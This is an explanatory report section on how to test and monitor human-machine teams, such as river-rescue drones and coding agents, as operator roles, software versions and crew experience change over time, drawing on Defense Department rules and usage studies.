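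The Department of Defense uses the term *cognitive instrumentation* for tools that record how an autonomous system perceives, reasons and plans. It describes this as an emerging method that can be expensive and produce too much data, and may still not explain what an AI component did. Recording the operator has limits too, because an eye tracker can show that they looked at a cue but not that they understood it.

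### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must examine at least eight subjects:

- the tasks of the whole system, including the person, and what might prevent it from achieving its goals;
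- how easy it is to use;
- its accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload;
- how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance;
- confidence between the user and the system;
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission;
- the instructions and support that users receive;
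- the effectiveness and suitability of the teaming itself.

The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. This is much broader than checking whether the machine meets its specification. But "workload" in the list means how much work the system can handle, not the strain on the operator. The list doesn't include pass marks or a comparison of the team with the person or the machine alone.

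The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The neural networks that flew the XQ-58A were trained with reinforcement learning, so the manual's procedures would not cover them. The rules on whether operators can predict a system's behaviour therefore do not apply to some of the least predictable systems.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook for developmental testers recommends adjusting the test to the operator's position. The last column applies its advice to the river drones.

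| Position of the person | Focus of the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Whether the interface explains recommendations well enough for an informed decision | Show real victims and logs, and count the right and wrong approvals |
| On the loop | Whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively | Make a drone drift off course during a radio call |
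| Out of the loop | Whether the system works reliably and decides accurately within the person's instructions | Cut the radio link and check that the drone stays in its search area |

According to the guidebook, testers can often study systems with a person in or on the loop in a simulator or another controlled setting, while a system that acts without a person may need testing in more realistic and changeable conditions. A drone whose operator moves between being in, on and out of the loop during a mission needs all three kinds of test. Tests of a person on the loop should also include anomalies that the machine doesn't detect, because otherwise they show only that the person responds to alarms.

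The guidebook describes the department's models and measures for human-machine teams as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Existing measures depend on test cases built for a single use, which don't show how well people and machines work as partners. Reaction time and accuracy may miss important parts of human performance, and questionnaires alone are not enough. The methods also assume that people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress.

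Developers therefore have to set many of their own standards. A fire service might decide before its trial that the team must find more people than either the commander or the drones would alone. It might also require commanders to reject at least eight in ten false alerts and to notice a stopped drone within 20 seconds. Those numbers would be matters of judgement, but setting them in advance would prevent the service from picking whichever measure turned out well.

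## How can an evaluation keep up with roles that change?

A trial result describes one version of a drone, one group of commanders and one way of dividing the work between them. All of these can change within a year, so a fire service that relies on last year's trial may be using results from a team that has since changed.

### Why a fixed test goes stale

Traditional military purchasing assumes that a system stays the same after the armed forces acquire it, according to the Department of Defense. Autonomous systems often change, because developers release new versions and a few systems can keep learning in service. The department gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Its operator might then have to steer it across bare fields that it used to cross alone, even though no developer had changed the software. A test of such a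 system shows only how it behaved at the time of the test.

The mission can change too. In another of the department's examples, an aircraft built for surveillance in a minor conflict relies on GPS, but commanders later need it in a major war where GPS doesn't work. An operator who used to study its camera images may then have to work out where the aircraft is.

In the early 1990s, human-computer interaction researcher John Carroll and his colleagues described a general pattern they called the task-artifact cycle. Designers build a tool (the artifact) to meet the requirements of people's tasks. Using the tool changes the tasks, and the changed tasks create requirements for the next tool. Suppose a fire service buys drones to search rivers faster. Its crews discover that a drone can also watch over the rescue boat, so the commander now has to divide the drones between finding victims and protecting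 rescuers, a decision that was not part of the original drone trial. The next version may have a mode for following the boat, which would change the commander's job again.

Testers also face a problem before the cycle begins, because designers need to know how a system will change people's work before the system or any experienced users exist. Woods and Dekker (2000) called this the envisioned-world problem in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*. Descriptions of the future also tend to have four weaknesses: several versions compete, each is vague, they may ignore research on similar changes, and their supporters are too confident that only the intended effects will follow. A concept of operations written before the first flight can have all four. Better forecasts would help with the first trial, but only further tests can show what crews do with the drones after a year.

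### Evidence that roles drift

The most detailed measurements come from AI agents that write software, because these products can log every approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

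Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) They had moved from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in, or from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". A test that counted only approvals would make it look as if they had stopped supervising.

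These figures don't prove that individuals changed that much. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and some may have replaced a default setting they never liked. The count of interruptions also doesn't show whether users stepped in at the right moments. But Anthropic found another sign that the software alone didn't cause the shift. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without the jumps one would expect if each new model had caused the increase.

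A software release can change the operator's role much faster. In August 2026, an automated check replaced step-by-step approval as the default for new sessions on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A February study of how carefully people approved steps would therefore be a poor guide to a typical new user's job in September.

The approver's role had also been weakening within single sessions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, even though their formal role stayed the same. The company was making a case for its own product, but the decline fits what vigilance researchers have found since the 1950s.

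Users also change what they use the agent for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. A test of only repair tasks would have represented a third of sessions at the start and less than a fifth at the end.

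### What experience changes

A robot study suggests how much a result can depend on who takes part. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded movements, in which the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Each person could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

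The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot explored significantly more with help from the experts or the intermediate group than alone, but not with help from novices. Evaluators might therefore conclude that the robot doesn't need an operator if they test it with novices, but not if they test it with experts.

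Asking people how ready they feel would not distinguish novices from experts. On average, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experts at 6.8, but the intermediate group rated theirs at only 4.2. People with some experience may have learned enough to notice their mistakes.

The study compared different people, so it can't show that its novices would come to behave like its experts. It had only five experts, and Jiang and colleagues appear to have analysed the 108 missions as if each came from a different person, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Operators in the 16 search missions did report managing their robots less closely over time, but they were relying on memory.

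### Separating the software from the crew

When the software and the crew change together, a before-and-after comparison can lead evaluators to credit the wrong one. In an invented example, a fire service tests version 1 of a drone with new crews, who find the victim in 60% of missions. A year later, it tests version 2 with the same crews, now experienced, who find the victim in 75%. The developer credits the new software with the 15-point gain, although the crews' experience may explain some or all of it.

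The service can check this with a crossed test, which adds the two missing combinations. Experienced crews fly version 1, and a fresh group of novices flies version 2.

| | Novice crews | Experienced crews | Gain from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Version 2 | 58% | 75% | 17 points |
| Gain from version 2 | −2 points | 3 points | |

Most of the gain comes from experience, which adds 14.5 points averaged over the two versions, while the new software adds half a point averaged over the two kinds of crew. If the service sends version 2 to a new station, it should expect a success rate of about 58%, not 75%, until the crews there have practised. Spending the upgrade money on training might save more people.

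In the table, version 2 also appears to help experienced crews and slightly hurt novices. That could happen if, for example, the new version asks fewer questions and relies on the commander to know when to step in. The service would need more missions to find out whether such a small difference is real.

Anthropic made a similar comparison using real sessions from the same month that involved similar work, which removed most of the difference in software. Users who appeared to be novices reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. But these ratings reflected knowledge of the subject, not practice with the agent. An AI model also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. A crossed test avoids these problems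 because testers decide who uses which version.

A crossed test needs separate novice crews for each version, preferably assigned at random, because crews don't stay novices for long. Experienced crews can fly both versions, with half starting on each. The developer has to keep version 1 working for the comparison. Crews that gained all their experience on version 1 may need a few weeks to drop habits that no longer suit version 2, so an early test could underestimate the new software.

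### What testers can do

The Department of Defense recommends continuous testing, in which one team tests the system throughout development and service and uses each result to plan the next test. Continuous testing can include several narrower remedies, some already in use and others mainly recommendations.

| Remedy | What it involves | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned concept of operations | Recording each change in who does what | A proposal that extends existing rules on software versions |
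| Role as a test factor | Varying the operator's role or experience deliberately | Tried in simulations |
| Tests of every transition | Testing each change of control as well as each mode | Common in research on cars; recommended for military systems |
| Repeated measurement | Testing the same crews over months | Rare; Jiang and colleagues plan to study repeated interventions |
| Task-by-task certification | Approving a team for one task at a time | Recommended for military systems; Waymo tests its remote staff by type of request |
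| Growth curves | Plotting failures over time to predict progress | Established for equipment reliability; recommended for autonomy |
| Retest triggers | Deciding in advance what will require a new test | Required of US military programmes |
| Monitoring in service | Using logs and regular exercises to detect change | In use for coding agents; Uber added driver monitoring after its crash |

### Recording roles as well as software

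Under its operational-test manual, the Department of Defense requires testers to track versions of AI models and their data, and to explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. The same approach could apply to the concept of operations. Each entry would state what changed in the operator's job and which earlier results still apply. For the river drones, an invented record might look like this:

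| Version | Operator's role | Cause of the change | Earlier results that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Approves every sighting after studying the images | Original design | Not applicable |
| 1.1 | Approves most sightings within two seconds | Habit, found in the flight logs | Flying and detection, but not the rejection of false alerts |
| 2.0 | Monitors while the drones track without asking | Software release | Flying only |
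| 2.1 | Also assigns a drone to watch the boat | The crews' own idea | Flying only, until someone tests searches with one drone fewer |

Versions 1.1 and 2.1 involve no change to the drone, so an ordinary list of software releases would omit them.

Once testers have a record of roles, they can treat the role as a test factor, a condition they vary on purpose, as Singh and Szajnfarber did in their minefield simulation. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Two software versions, two levels of experience and two roles make eight combinations, and varying weather or darkness adds more.

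One way to save effort is combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense lists among its methods. Testers choose a small set of cases that still includes every combination of any two conditions. Four cases are enough here:

- Version 1, novice crew, commander approves every sighting
- Version 1, experienced crew, commander approves only doubtful ones
- Version 2, novice crew, commander approves only doubtful ones
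- Version 2, experienced crew, commander approves every sighting

These cases could reveal a fault that occurs whenever novices handle only doubtful sightings. But the service would need all eight cases to cleanly separate how much each condition contributes to success.

### Testing transitions and returning crews

An operator can be in, on or out of the loop, which gives six possible changes from one position to another. The Department of Defense considers a smooth return from "out" to "in" at a critical moment especially important. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if an automated check blocks three of the agent's actions in a row, or 20 in one session. The user then resumes approving actions after a long time without doing so, just when the agent has been attempting actions that the check flagged as risky. Testing automatic and manual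 approval separately would miss this situation.

Testers should also treat a software update as a transition. A commander who is used to version 1 may wait for a drone to request permission before it tracks, but version 2 never does. Testers should therefore test crews during their first few missions after an update and again once they have settled in.

To follow slower changes, testers can measure the same crews in their first week, after three months and after a year. Each round should be equally difficult but put the victims in different places, so that crews can't succeed by remembering where they were. Testers can also run some rounds without the drone's help to detect skill loss. They need to track who leaves, because the average score will rise if the weakest commanders quit, even if nobody has improved.

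Testing the same people repeatedly also requires fewer of them. Suppose the time commanders take to notice a stopped drone has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and their times in two rounds have a correlation of 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-second change in the average at the usual significance level, testers need about 21 commanders if they test each one twice. With different people in each round, they would need about 64 per round, or 128 in all.

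### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense suggests approving an autonomous system for a limited set of tasks and adding more as it proves reliable. This task-based certification resembles the way people earn qualifications during training. A river team might first receive approval for daytime searches in which the commander confirms every sighting. Night searches would need another test, as would standing permission for the drones to track on their own. If the operator's role in one task changed, the service would have to renew only that approval.

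The department's method tests how well people and machines perform a task together, but it certifies only the system. For a human-machine team, the certificate should also state the operator's role and how much practice the crew needs. Otherwise a station could use an approval based on tests with experienced commanders to justify putting recruits in charge.

The department acknowledges that realistic test scenarios are expensive to create and that judging complex decisions can be subjective. Separate tests can also miss problems that arise when tasks coincide. A commander may pass tests on confirming a sighting, replacing a drone with a low battery and directing the boat, yet fail when all three are needed within a minute. The service therefore needs to test full missions as well.

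### Plotting progress

Engineers have long used growth curves to predict how reliable equipment will become as they find and fix faults. The Department of Defense recommends similar curves for autonomous systems, based on measures such as wrong decisions or losses of control. A common formula for the total number of failures N after t hours is:

N = a × t^b

Testers estimate a and b from the data. If b is less than 1, failures are becoming rarer. Suppose a river team has missed 20 alerts after 100 flight hours, 40 after 400 and 60 after 900. These figures fit the formula with a = 2 and b = 0.5. The team was missing about one alert every 10 hours at 100 hours and one every 30 hours at 900 hours. If the trend continues, the team will be missing about one every 40 hours at 1,600 hours.

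The trend may not continue, because the curve reflects both software fixes and the crew's learning. If half of the commanders leave, the rate of missed alerts could climb back to an earlier level even though the drone has improved. Testers can reduce this problem by marking each software release on the chart and drawing separate curves for new and experienced crews.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate always moves in one direction. If commanders improved for six months and then became careless, the curve would predict progress just as their performance started to decline. The department warns that most growth models don't account for changes in the environment either.

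### Deciding when to test again

Programmes under the operational-test manual must state in advance which criteria will trigger new tests after a system enters service. The Department of Defense also requires monitoring for changes in design or environment, as it does for autonomous weapons. It mentions new sensors, new data and changing threats, but sets no thresholds and doesn't list changes in operators' habits. A fire service could add those itself, as in these invented triggers:

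| What the service observes | Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each sighting | The median falls to half of what it was in the trial | Rejection of false alerts |
| Crew experience | More than a third of commanders have flown fewer than ten missions | Full missions with new crews |
| Manual takeovers | The monthly rate doubles | Handovers and the reasons for them |
| Use of the drones | Crews regularly do something outside the concept of operations | The new task, alone and in a full mission |
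| Software | A release changes what the commander sees or decides | The affected role and the first missions after the update |

Triggers can be too sensitive. If a service checks ten independent measures every month, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, at least one will do so in about 40% of months. The service could wait until a measure crosses its threshold two months in a row before repeating an expensive trial, but act at once on anything that might endanger people.

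Operators may also change their behaviour to avoid a trigger. The Department of Defense cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. A commander who knows that quick approvals attract attention could wait a few seconds before clicking, without looking at the image any more carefully.

For this reason, logs have to be part of a broader monitoring system. The department recommends combining them with user feedback, regular exercises in realistic scenarios, and red teams that try to make the system fail. For example, if logs show that a commander approved a sighting in two seconds, an exercise with a false sighting can test whether that was enough time.

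If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the Department of Defense wants programmes to be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. This is sensible for software, but it also returns the operator to an earlier role. A commander who joined after version 2 came out may never have had to approve sightings one by one. The service should therefore practise returning to version 1 before it has to.

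### Cost, small samples and no stable baseline

The most obvious objection to testing after delivery is its cost. The Department of Defense acknowledges that such testing needs a continuing supply of staff and equipment and can disrupt normal operations. It also says that current policy doesn't always support continuous testing, and that it may be optimistic to expect companies' tests, military tests and operator training to merge efficiently.

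One option is to make many of the tests smaller. The department suggests code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software separate from the rest so that changes elsewhere need only light testing. This works well for many updates, but it could miss a change of role. For example, a developer might class an alert's colour as non-critical, but a commander could overlook a paler alert and remain unaware of a victim. Before choosing the lighter test, somebody should check whether the update changes what the operator sees, decides or has time to do.

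Small samples are a harder problem, since a fire service may stage only a few dozen live missions a year. Even with 100 independent missions in each cell of the invented crossed test, the 12-point gain from experience on version 1 would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The crossed design helps because every mission contributes to both comparisons. Averaged over the two versions, the gain from experience is 14.5 points with a margin of about 9, so the service could be fairly sure that experience matters. The margin for the software's effect is also about 9 points, so the test couldn't rule out a useful improvement or a harmful decline. Simulators can supply more missions.

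The deepest objection is that there may be nothing fixed to test. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs of QinetiQ, a British defence company that runs test ranges, raised it in a 2019 naval engineering conference paper, *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*. The paper points out that a new version may be in acceptance testing while the armed forces are still changing how they plan to use it, so there may be "no stable baseline". A system that learns may even change in response to the test, so repeating the test could give a different result.

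They propose building up evidence in steps. For an autonomous aircraft that will work with crewed jets, the sequence is:

1. Testers simulate everything.
2. Real aircraft supply live data to the autonomous software, which runs on a test bench.
3. The autonomous aircraft flies, while the pilots it works with sit in simulators.
4. Both kinds of aircraft fly, in separate airspace.
5. Testers gradually reduce the distance between them.

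Testers save the data from each scenario and run it again after the software changes. Figueiredo and colleagues also suggest putting a fixed set of rules in control of the learning software. Testers could verify those rules thoroughly even if the learning software kept changing. Figueiredo and colleagues also call for regular requalification throughout the system's life.

QinetiQ had tried parts of this by 2019, connecting its test range in the Hebrides to simulators in Farnborough, about 900 kilometres away. But the connections approved so far carried data only from real aircraft to simulators, and the third step also needs data to travel from simulators to real aircraft. The rule-based controller was still a research product. The plan also leaves user trials until after the fifth step, when changing the operator's role is likely to be expensive, although Figueiredo and colleagues want users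 involved earlier.

Without a stable baseline, testers cannot reach a permanent verdict, but they can still make useful comparisons. They can freeze a copy of the software for the length of a trial, record the concept of operations in force, and test the previous version alongside the new one. Each trial can then be compared with the one before it, even if the first and latest versions have little in common. Testers cannot hold a crew constant in the same way, so each new trial should include some people who have never used the system.
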